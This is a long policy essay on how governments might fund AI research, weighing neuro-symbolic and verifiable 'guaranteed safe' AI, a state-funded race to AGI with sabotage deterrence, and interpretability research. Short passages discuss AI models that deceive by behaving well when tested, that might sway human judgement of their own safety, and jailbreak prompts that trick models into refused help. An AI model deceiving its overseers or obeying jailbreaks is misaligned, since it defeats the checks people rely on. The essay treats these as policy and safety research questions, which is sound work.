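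He also called statistical systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". An engineer can add a distortion to a picture of a panda that no person would notice, and a vision system will then identify the panda as a gibbon with 99% certainty. Systems in the hoped-for third wave would use models of how things come about. To recognise a handwritten 4, for instance, a system would use a model of how the hand moves to draw one, and might need only one or two examples instead of 50,000.

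DARPA wanted to bring the first two waves together, but its scheme does not commit it to neuro-symbolic AI, and it spread its money widely. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists symbolic reasoning and hybrid methods alongside statistical learning among the techniques in the agency's more than 30 AI programmes. The claim that neuro-symbolic AI should be the third wave comes from the researchers Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, and Carchidi adopts it.

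### The limits of machine learning

Carchidi argues that larger models and more computing will not fix machine learning's weaknesses. Some of his best evidence comes from Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that works through problems in steps, solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles but only 37.3% of a randomised version. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows explicit rules, solved every puzzle in every version at a fraction of the cost, and its answers were guaranteed to be correct. In another test, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, and all 25 models they tested became less accurate.

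Carchidi also cites ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns new skills. Claude 3.5 and o1-preview each scored 21%. When OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, he discounted the result because OpenAI had trained the model on the public examples and used a lot of computing power.

More recent results have weakened that evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5%. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, gives 98% for Google's model at 52 cents per task, so heavy computing is no longer much of an objection, though training on similar puzzles might be. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, is more informative here because it gave models unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. According to the foundation, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and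 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September. The first score supports Carchidi's view that skill at one kind of puzzle does not carry over well to another, but the rise within six months counts heavily against his view that the weakness is built in.

His point about guarantees has held up better. A score of 98% is an average, and a user cannot tell in advance which 2% of answers will be wrong. Fast Downward can guarantee each answer, but only after someone has written the problem in its formal language. Researchers at Arizona State University therefore propose a system in which a language model generates an answer, a symbolic program checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails.

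Carchidi defines neuro-symbolic AI broadly, though. He counts AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, as a precedent because it joins neural networks to a search procedure, and he notes a claim that o3 is neuro-symbolic too. If that claim is right, companies are already building hybrids, and the success of the newest models may be as much evidence for his argument as against it. AlphaGo is also a poor example of interpretable AI, since nobody can readily follow how its networks judge a position. Funding neuro-symbolic research might therefore make AI more reliable without making it much easier to understand.

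### What he asks for

The money in Carchidi's proposal is modest. He wants the White House's AI office to make neuro-symbolic research a priority across agencies, and Congress to raise budgets for basic research. NSF should add one more National AI Research Institute, with about $20 million over five years, to work on neuro-symbolic methods for a field such as health care. It should explicitly not aim for AGI. (His remaining recommendation is about export controls.)

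Carchidi states that the existing institutes represent "$500 billion in total investment" as of 2023, evidently a slip for $500 million. In May 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven new institutes and said that it and its partners had invested close to half a billion dollars since the programme began. The seven awards average $20 million, so Carchidi is asking for one more institute of the usual size, which would add about 4% to the programme's total funding.

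### Strategic Computing

Carchidi's warning about AGI is based on Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost over $1 billion, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020). DARPA planned it as a pyramid, with better chips and parallel computers at the base, military applications in the middle and machine intelligence at the top. Just below the top was a generic *expert system*, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. It was supposed to serve many subjects, unlike earlier expert systems, which had each covered one narrow subject.

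Japan had announced its own national AI programme in 1982, and Washington feared, as it does now, losing its lead in technology. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the basic technology and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted specific applications to drive the research. The Good Science Project credits Cooper with winning Washington's support for the DARPA programme, because he was willing to name the applications in advance. They included a driverless land vehicle and an assistant for pilots.

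The programme never produced a generic expert system. Rules that worked in one setting failed in another, and a vision system for driving could not be adapted to a factory. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, cites as one difficulty the massive amounts of common-sense knowledge that expert systems needed. Budget cuts from late 1985 made matters worse, and by 1990 the original AI goals had disappeared.

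Carchidi sees the same mistake today when policymakers watch one technique succeed in some areas and conclude that general intelligence is close. But an opponent can use the same history against him, because Strategic Computing funded symbolic AI, the interpretable kind. DARPA paid for systems made of explicit rules, and they broke down outside narrow settings. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) told the Senate that such systems have limited reach because writing rules by hand is slow and expensive. Strategic Computing did best in speech recognition and language understanding, and Salisbury attributes this partly to greater computing power, which supports the case for scaling up more than it supports Carchidi's.

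Carchidi concedes that over-indulging symbolic AI harmed the field. He replies that a hybrid keeps the ability to learn, which expert systems lacked, and that the real error is to over-indulge any one approach. This is fair, but it makes the history a reason to avoid every large bet, including one on neuro-symbolic AI. An institute costing $4 million a year is not a large bet. Strategic Computing gives little reason either to oppose it or to expect it to produce the next paradigm.

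Timing may also explain the failure. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the programme's goals were premature. Neural networks also took a long time to succeed, and Carchidi himself cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models grew by almost eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and GPT-4. A funder who had given up on neural networks for good after their early disappointments would have been wrong, and giving up on symbolic methods could be a mistake too.

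### Guarantees without an interpretable model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal that AI systems should come with a mathematical guarantee of safety, because they think testing can never rule out a failure that the testers did not find. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is built on the same idea. In both, software called a *verifier* checks the AI's behaviour against a mathematical model of its surroundings, the *world model*. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Where a full proof is not feasible, the verifier can put an upper limit on the chance of violating the specification.

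For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification might rule out any sequence that could be used in a pathogen. The world model would describe how sequences relate to disease, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each order stayed below a set limit. People would need to understand the world model rather than the AI that handles the orders, which may be easier. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than any strategy for playing well.

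The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each one, the system stays safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A system that acts for a long time therefore needs either an extremely accurate world model or frequent new checks.

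Writing the specification is also difficult. Engineers already write formal specifications for aircraft controllers, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful advice" for a chatbot. A measurable stand-in for harm may work until a capable system starts optimising against it. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate or less interpretable. They propose that the verifier check the system's actions against every human behaviour in a broad set, without predicting which one will occur. However, fewer useful actions will pass as the set gets wider.

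One objection to the proposal is that the world may be too complex to model. Proponents reply that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This does not quite answer the objection, because the proposal needs a model that people can trust, and the AI's could be accurate but consist of weights that no human could audit. The more limited applications that proponents suggest look more promising, such as a computer that provably refuses a login without the right credentials, or replacements for old software that are proven to contain no bugs.

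### What would change their minds

Rudin says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, but she allows that one may exist. Under the stronger of her two rules, a court or hospital could use a black box if no interpretable model performed as well. So if skilled teams repeatedly failed to build an interpretable model that matched the black box on an important task, such as reading X-rays, she would have to accept the black box there. With enough such cases, her argument would apply to few tasks. Better post-hoc explanations would weaken her argument only if their error rates were low and well measured.

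Carchidi does not name a result that would prove him wrong, and his wide definition of neuro-symbolic AI makes such a result hard to find. A fair test would decide in advance which systems count as hybrids. His argument would then look wrong if purely learned models ignored irrelevant details, matched planners such as Fast Downward at similar cost, and could give assurances about individual answers. It would also look wrong if several years of funded work on hybrids produced nothing more dependable than the models companies already sold.

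Dalrymple and colleagues judge the approach by whether anyone can build world models that are both accurate enough and open to inspection. They call it an empirical question whether building such models is easier than making the AI's own decision procedure interpretable, and they expect the answer to vary by domain. If researchers could extract a readable procedure from a trained network and prove it safe directly, they would not need a separate world model.

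## The case for funding general-purpose capability first

Carchidi was answering people who want governments to pay for the most capable AI possible, as soon as possible. Few of them deny that understanding such systems would be useful. They put capability first because they expect a country without it to have little influence over how anyone uses AI, and because they think capable systems will help with many other problems, including safety.

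### What the Commission asked for

The best-known version of this view is the first of ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commissioners urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

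They asked Congress for two measures. The first would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts and would fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to pursue the goal. The second would direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before commercial ones, so in a shortage a chipmaker would have to supply the AGI project before its ordinary customers.

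The recommendation doesn't specify a budget or an agency to run the programme, and it doesn't require that anyone understand the resulting system. It also defines AGI in two incompatible ways. The systems would be "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but would also surpass the smartest people at every task. A system that equalled a good accountant, lawyer and chemist would meet only the first standard.

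The Commission has since shifted its emphasis. In 2025 it asked for a national quantum technology programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights from the latest report concern security checks on Chinese models and conditions on chip exports. The Genesis Mission's founding order also invokes the Manhattan Project, but the mission mostly funds the use of AI in science.

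### A lead as a form of security

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's main argument is about rivalry. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, especially where the first mover gains most. Security here means national power. Attackers could still trick or steal a country's model even if it were the most capable in the world.

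AI may reward a lead more than most technologies do, because AI can help to build better AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is central to the American debate on technology controls, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye describes "AIR-10", a hypothetical automated researcher that fits ten years of AI progress into one. If one country had AIR-10 six months before its rival, it would make about five years' progress in that time while the rival made half a year's, so a lead that hardly matters today could become very large.

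But competitors can copy advances in AI. They can put questions to a model through its public service and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Public money spent on staying ahead would then help the followers as well. Supporters of the race can reply that this is a reason to guard the models better. But the surest protection against distillation is to keep the best model off the market, which means the developer loses the income from it.

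There is also some doubt about whether China is trying to build AGI first. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). But the Commission's chapter describes a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a 2024 initiative to spread AI through industry, neither of which need involve AGI. It also finds the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. A supporter might reasonably reply that the United States should protect its lead, and that China's intentions could change faster than America could build a programme. This is an argument for spending as a precaution, and the amount ought to depend on how likely the danger is.

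China may not need the most capable models to gain an advantage, either. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the research group of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that Chinese factories using open models will generate valuable industrial data whether or not China has the most advanced hardware. An American AGI programme would do little to stop China from gaining that data.

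### The risk of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a different problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They agree with the Commission that very advanced AI could give one state overwhelming power, but argue that rivals would therefore not let a Manhattan Project for it finish. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They expect the threat of such attacks to deter every side from a bid for dominance, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

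A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a rival believes that a project has probability $p$ of producing a decisive advantage, that this advantage would cost it $L$, and that a successful attack would cost it $C$, including any retaliation. It gains from attacking if

$$pL > C.$$

If $L$ is 100 and $C$ is 20, the rival attacks once it estimates $p$ at above 20%. A government that announces a race to AGI raises the rival's estimate of $p$, and the large data centres needed are hard to hide.

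One reply is that a rival could not estimate $p$ with any confidence, because progress in software has few outward signs, and a state in doubt might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power. But doubt could also push a nervous government to attack early, so this is not very reassuring. A better reply is that a private company close to the same goal would be just as threatening, because the danger comes from the lead, whoever pays for it. Refusing public money would not remove that danger. Public money does change how the project looks from abroad, since a foreign government would find it easier to see a company's product as commerce than to see a programme with military priority for chips that way.

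Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to make more of its own AI chips and to compete in the economic and military use of AI, so they are not against capability in general.

### Guarding the work, and paying for it

Laye begins his case for government leadership with espionage. In *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, published in the Washington Examiner, he argues that Silicon Valley has no strategic experience of counterespionage, while the Chinese state can organise its whole country's effort. He wants the US government to take over responsibility for security from the laboratories.

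The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union even though the US Army ran the project's security. Governments can also protect a company's secrets without paying for its research. An intelligence agency could vet staff, test defences and warn of attacks for a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. The best reply is that a government that pays for the work can make strict security a condition of the contract, while a company can ignore advice.

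Chinese state direction may be less of an advantage than Laye suggests. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites research on China's "guidance funds", which combine state and private capital to invest in strategic industries. The researchers found that most of these funds fall short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, poor management and fear of risk.

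A more basic objection is that private firms already do this work. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen of RAND and Craig Martell, a former chief AI officer of the Pentagon, put the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4% of US output a year, or $100 billion today. That figure fits the peak years better than the average. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over five years, nearer 0.2% of the roughly $1,000 billion the economy produced in that time. Even $100 billion is far less than the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that four American technology companies planned for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that would go into data centres for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government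 Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that some observers consider the AI build-out the largest technology-driven investment of its kind.

Supporters of public funding mostly reply that the government should fund something different, and few still ask for a larger version of what companies are already building. Chessen and Martell want public money for alternative technical approaches, because private investment leans heavily towards generative AI. Laye would fund brain-inspired and symbolic systems, and Carchidi would also welcome symbolic ones.

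By July 2025, Laye had given up on a second Manhattan Project. He cites the workshop that used AIR-10, where six professional forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could run such a project directly, partly because the talent works for private companies. He instead proposes a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the partnership that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The government would define the target, set tests, coordinate computing power, handle security and fund a few ambitious projects. He is certain that AIR-10 would follow within a year, but nothing in the workshop supports that certainty. The comparison with Warp Speed also has a weakness, because the government knew before it paid that a vaccine's success would be measured by counting infections in two groups, and no comparable test exists for AGI.

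### General methods and hand-built ones

Another argument comes from the history of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, observed in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, did well for a while, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computing power. He cites a speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA in the 1970s, in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. He gives similar examples from chess, Go and computer vision.

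He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computing. If a dollar buys twice as much every two years, it buys 32 times as much after ten. The extra computation improves methods that can use it, but not handwritten rules. On this view, the rules a government pays experts to write will soon be obsolete.

The pattern concerns performance, and a public body may care about other things. Fast Downward, the planning program in Carchidi's evidence, offers a guarantee that a learned model may not, even if the model scores higher on some other test. Supporters can answer that a general model could learn to use such a program as a tool, as some hybrids already do.

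Advocates of early funding seldom mention that a government that waits can buy the same capability for less if falling computing prices make it cheaper every year. At the rate above, a training run whose computing costs $320 million today would cost $10 million in a decade. The reason to fund capability *first* is that a rival might not wait, so the argument from computing prices depends on the argument from rivalry.

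Sutton's history also gives little guidance on which general method to fund. Laye thinks computing power is only about half of what AGI needs, and that the rest is new algorithms and an accurate representation of the physical world. He believes American companies neglect both.

### One system for many purposes

A government has thousands of tasks that involve reading, writing and judgement. Chessen and Martell describe AGI as a general-purpose technology and suggest uses in education, health care, public administration and cyber defence. If each agency bought its own narrow system, each would pay separately for data, development and security checks.

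Suppose that a general model costs $F$ to build and $a$ to adapt to each task, and that a separate narrow system costs $c$ per task. The general model is cheaper for any number of tasks above

$$n = \frac{F}{c-a}.$$

To use invented figures, if a general-purpose model cost $500 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each task, and a narrow system cost $6 million per task, the general-purpose model would be cheaper overall beyond 100 tasks. A large government has more tasks than that.

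If 100 services share one model, a weakness in it could affect all of them on the same day, whereas a mistake in the tax office's scorecard affects only the tax office. The usual reply is that one well-funded team can also repair all the services at once, as happens with widely used software. This works for faults that people can find and fix. Faults that nobody can locate inside a neural network are harder, and for those the argument for a single general system depends on the interpretability research that was supposed to come later.

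A government could also rent a model, in which case someone else has already paid $F$. Whether renting is good enough depends on how much the government trusts the supplier.

### Independence from foreign suppliers

For many Europeans, that trust is the main issue. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) that since 2017 about 70% of the large models that other AI products depend on had come from the United States. Three American companies also held over 65% of Europe's cloud market. A hospital that relies on an American model is subject to a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's laws, and it may lose access in a dispute unrelated to health care.

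In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. She compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments share. The comparison fits in one way, because no European country could easily afford a frontier AI effort alone.

It may be too expensive even for all of them. Chessen and Martell thought training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, which is over 2,000 times the budget of OpenEuroLLM, the EU-backed project to build open language models. A European model would probably also run on American-designed chips, so critics can say that public money would only shift the dependence from models to chips. But a chip keeps working after a government has bought it, whereas a company can switch off a hosted model at any time.

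The House Homeland Security Committee raised a similar worry about the United States in November 2026, concluding that the country lacks a competitive American alternative to China's open-weight models. Developers of such models publish the weights, so anyone can run and modify them. The committee compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which took years and billions of dollars to remove. One of its recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative".

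*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Uren says the committee is vague about the security risks and notes that DoorDash, one of the companies it questioned, already treats all output from such models as untrusted. He still supports an American alternative, because he expects firms to keep turning to Chinese models without one.

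These customers chose a model that was good enough, cheap and easy to adapt over the most capable one available. Independence is therefore a good reason for a government to fund a capable open model, but a poor one for racing to AGI. An open model would also help researchers examining its internals, so some of the money would support both capability and interpretability.

### Letting capable systems do the safety research

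Some people at AI laboratories have argued that advanced AI should help make AI safe. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, proposed in *Introducing Superalignment* to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but disbanded the team in 2024. If capable systems can do alignment research cheaply and in large numbers, paying people to do interpretability research by hand may be a slow way to use a small budget.

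The plan is circular, because people would have to trust safety research done by a system whose own safety is the open question. Its defenders reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A small, simple program can check a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, and the verifier in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues relies on this. But few safety questions come in a form that such a program can check. People would have to use their own judgement to assess a claim that a model has no hidden aim, and a capable system might be good at influencing that judgement.

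A company could also use the same automated researcher to make AI more capable, and may find that more profitable. A government persuaded by this argument would therefore need to reserve part of the system's work for safety before paying for any of it, a condition the Commission did not ask for.

### Calls for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed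 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The Commission wanted to pay companies like these to go faster. If several of their leaders think the frontier is already moving too fast, it is hard to justify a subsidy for speed by saying the industry needs one. These leaders may not be impartial, since an agreed pace could protect the leading companies from competitors behind them. The argument from rivalry still holds, because a slowdown in America alone would give China time to catch up, and a supporter of the Commission could even call that a reason for the state to take over. The European case is hardly affected, because a public model a year behind the best American ones does not advance the frontier.

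The hope that capable systems will do the safety research is easier to challenge. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most capable systems in the world and can use them for safety research before anyone else can. Yet their leaders want frontier AI development to slow down, which suggests that they do not expect this help to arrive fast enough by itself.

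## The case for funding research that explains general-purpose models

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argued that companies might soon build overwhelmingly powerful models that nobody understood, but that researchers had a real chance of learning to interpret the models first. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would find a model's faults before anyone relies on it. More than a year after the essay, he called for a slower pace of development to allow more time for this work.

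Supporters of this research think governments mostly don't have to choose between AI that people understand and AI that does more things. A government can use the most capable model it can get and also pay for research into how that model works. The research then allows it to use the model where mistakes could do serious harm, without replacing a language model with a scorecard. But the research still competes with other projects for money, so supporters have to show that it will produce something governments can use, and in time.

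### The adoption argument

The case for this research starts from a warning in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, part of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI. The commissioners wrote that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, officials will refuse to adopt them, operators will avoid them and Congress will stop funding them. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* summed up the danger as AI systems that "stall out" and proposed interpretability research as a remedy.

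A month later the White House made much the same argument in its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. Engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. This makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. Breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the country get more out of the same systems.

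An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose an agency gains 10 from deploying a sound model and loses 100 from deploying one with a serious hidden fault. It should deploy a model only if the chance of a fault is below about 9%, so it should not deploy one with a 20% chance. Now suppose the agency has an inspection tool that passes every sound model and catches 90% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 models with a 20% chance of a fault, 80 sound ones and 2 faulty ones pass. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of a fault, and the agency can deploy it. If the tool catches only half of the faulty models, 10 of them pass, the chance is 11%, and the agency still should not deploy. If the agency had put the chance of a fault at 5% before any inspection, it would have deployed the model without the tool.

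So the research increases adoption only if it yields fairly accurate tools, and only in doubtful cases. Good tests of the model's behaviour would also increase it. Amodei wants to look inside the model because he considers behaviour poor evidence about deceit, since a deceptive model would behave well when tested. He compares such tests to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist.

It is less clear that opacity is the main thing holding agencies back. The Action Plan also attributes slow adoption to complex regulation and a lack of clear standards, and the Atlantic Council (2026) reports confirmed use of AI in at least two American military operations, in Venezuela and Iran. If those systems were anything like today's frontier models, the military used them even though nobody could fully explain them. In that case, interpretability research would mostly make existing uses safer, and might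 end some of them. NSCAI noted that people trust machines too much as well as too little, and an accurate scan would find problems in some models that agencies are happy with. That is a good reason to fund the research, but supporters usually give a different reason to officials who want more AI in use.

The adoption argument is strongest where the law requires reasons for decisions. Amodei's example is mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. The third bank could lawfully let its language model decide only if the bank could find the model's real grounds for each refusal. But the first bank's scorecard already meets that requirement, so the benefit of the research is limited to what the language model does better than the scorecard.

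### Letting outsiders look inside

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) made a bolder claim in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a submission to the White House as it prepared the Action Plan. They expect the companies that can explain AI to dominate the industry, because the most valuable thing in an advanced model is knowledge that people do not yet have. Researchers have extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. One of the grandmasters later became world champion, though the lessons may not have helped him win. Other researchers have found tens of thousands of features, internal patterns that may represent recognisable ideas, in the biology model Evo 2, and are searching them for new facts about genomes. In cases like these, understanding the model is much of the reason for having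 it, which is the best support for the view that funders need not choose between interpretability and general capability.

Their analogies are weaker. They compare interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies design medicines instead of guessing. But aspirin was sold for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, so a product can succeed for a long time without an explanation. They also compare today's AI companies to AOL, which controlled access to the internet and lost to companies such as Google that made the web understandable. But a search engine helps people find pages, which is quite different from discovering the mechanism inside a neural network.

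In the more practical part of their submission, Bau and colleagues say researchers need *computational transparency*, the ability to inspect a model's internal calculations. In early 2025 they found that research on models that reason in steps was concentrating on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with published weights. OpenAI had released such models earlier, and theirs were better, but it had not published their weights.

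Publishing weights lets anyone copy the model, so one proposal is a standard based on the National Deep Inference Fabric, which already serves open models. Researchers send their code to run on the secure computers that hold the model. They get the results, while the company keeps the weights, monitors what the code does and limits how much data can leave.

They ask for three things:

- lasting funds for projects such as the Fabric
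- a working group at NIST on standards for interpretability and control
- computers set aside for interpretability research at NSF, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon

Some of the signatories stand to benefit. Bau directs the Fabric, McGrath co-founded a company that sells interpretability work, and another signatory's laboratory audits models under contract. The access problem is still real. A government can pay for the secure computers, but it cannot use a grant to oblige a company to put its best model on them. One way around this is to fund open models. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million to a set of open models for science, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Researchers will be able to study those models freely, but what they learn may not apply to the frontier models that agencies buy.

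Amodei is less worried about resources. He thinks academics can do many parts of this work without huge computers. He asks governments for disclosure rules and chip export controls, but not for research money.

### Three uses inside a model

The Federation of American Scientists names three ways interpretability could make today's models more reliable in high-stakes work. In each, researchers would use their knowledge of a model's internal workings to make precise changes to it.

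One use of this research is correcting outdated facts. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so after a government falls it may keep naming the old prime minister. Retraining the model to fix one fact is expensive. In *model editing*, engineers look for the part of the network that supplies the fact, alter it so that the model gives the new name, and test whether everything else still works. A good edit also updates the answers to related questions, such as who can now sign a treaty, without changing who the model names as prime minister of a neighbouring country.

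The Federation admits that editing has made models perform worse in general. If each edit spoiled just one in 10,000 unrelated answers, 1,000 edits could spoil as many as 10% of them. A better account of how networks store knowledge might allow edits that do less damage. In the meantime, a foreign ministry can give the model a current briefing to read with each question, although the model may still answer from what it learned in training.

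Interpretability could also help engineers remove secrets from a model. Models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can extract it with the right prompts. Unusual combinations of words, such as those in a confidential blueprint, are especially exposed, and the Federation expects these attacks to work better as models grow. In *machine unlearning*, engineers adjust the network until it stops producing the material they want it to forget, then check that its other abilities have survived. The Federation reports that this method, too, reduces performance. Interpretability could show engineers where the model stores the material, so that they can change less of the network. It might also show whether the material has gone or has only become harder to extract.

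The simplest way for a government to protect its own secrets is not to train models on them. Unlearning is more useful against dangerous knowledge that a model has inferred from ordinary science, but that knowledge is also the hardest to separate from what working chemists need.

The last use is resisting misuse. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help its developer meant it to refuse. Developers find jailbreaks by trying them, so they never know how many are left. Amodei suggests that if researchers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. They would have to identify the internal activity that goes with a dangerous answer, watch for it while the model runs, and stop the answer however the user worded the request.

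The Federation mentions no side effects for this use, but it also reports less progress. Researchers have analysed how models process harmful prompts but have not yet made the hoped-for breakthrough. The method also depends on someone controlling the running model, because users can remove the safeguard if the developer has published the weights.

### What the Federation recommends

The Federation's first recommendation is to fund basic interpretability research. A council of science officials would make it a strategic priority in the next national plan for AI research, the White House budget office would tell agencies to follow the plan, and Congress would provide the money. Besides grants and prizes, the Federation suggests tax credits and *advance market commitments*, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone makes it.

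The administration has taken up much of this. The Action Plan called for the same priority and for the DARPA-led programme that became AI Forge. In September 2025, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) told agencies to emphasise "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems". Work on the national plan moved more slowly. In January 2026 the House Science Committee could cite only a request for public comments on it, issued the previous April.

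In their guidance for 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) want agencies to favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) also tells agencies to carry more of the cost where private investors have little incentive. Interpretability may or may not meet these criteria. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) argues that companies have the resources for explanation research but the wrong incentives, while universities have the right incentives but too few resources. Yet Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which suggests that companies will pay for at least some of it.

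The second recommendation is for agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups to sign joint research agreements. Government experts, who have information about threats that companies lack, would attack a model to find its weaknesses. Interpretability researchers would trace each weakness to its cause inside the network, and the developer would fix it. This is the easiest of the three recommendations to try on a small scale, because one agency and one company could start with a single model. A trial would also soon show whether knowing the cause of a weakness leads to a better fix.

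### A purchasing preference without a measure

The third recommendation is that agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. The Federation of American Scientists would have them count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. One way to do that is to compare bids by

$$\text{adjusted cost} = P + qL$$

where $P$ is the price, $q$ is the chance of a serious failure that nobody catches in advance, and $L$ is the loss it would cause. Say that $L$ is $100 million. An opaque system costs $10 million and has a $q$ of 5%, so its adjusted cost is $15 million. A better-understood rival costs $12 million and has a $q$ of 2%, which makes $14 million, and it wins. But if the opaque system's $q$ is really 3%, its adjusted cost is $13 million and the contract should go the other way. The decision depends on a difference of two percentage points that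 no one can currently measure.

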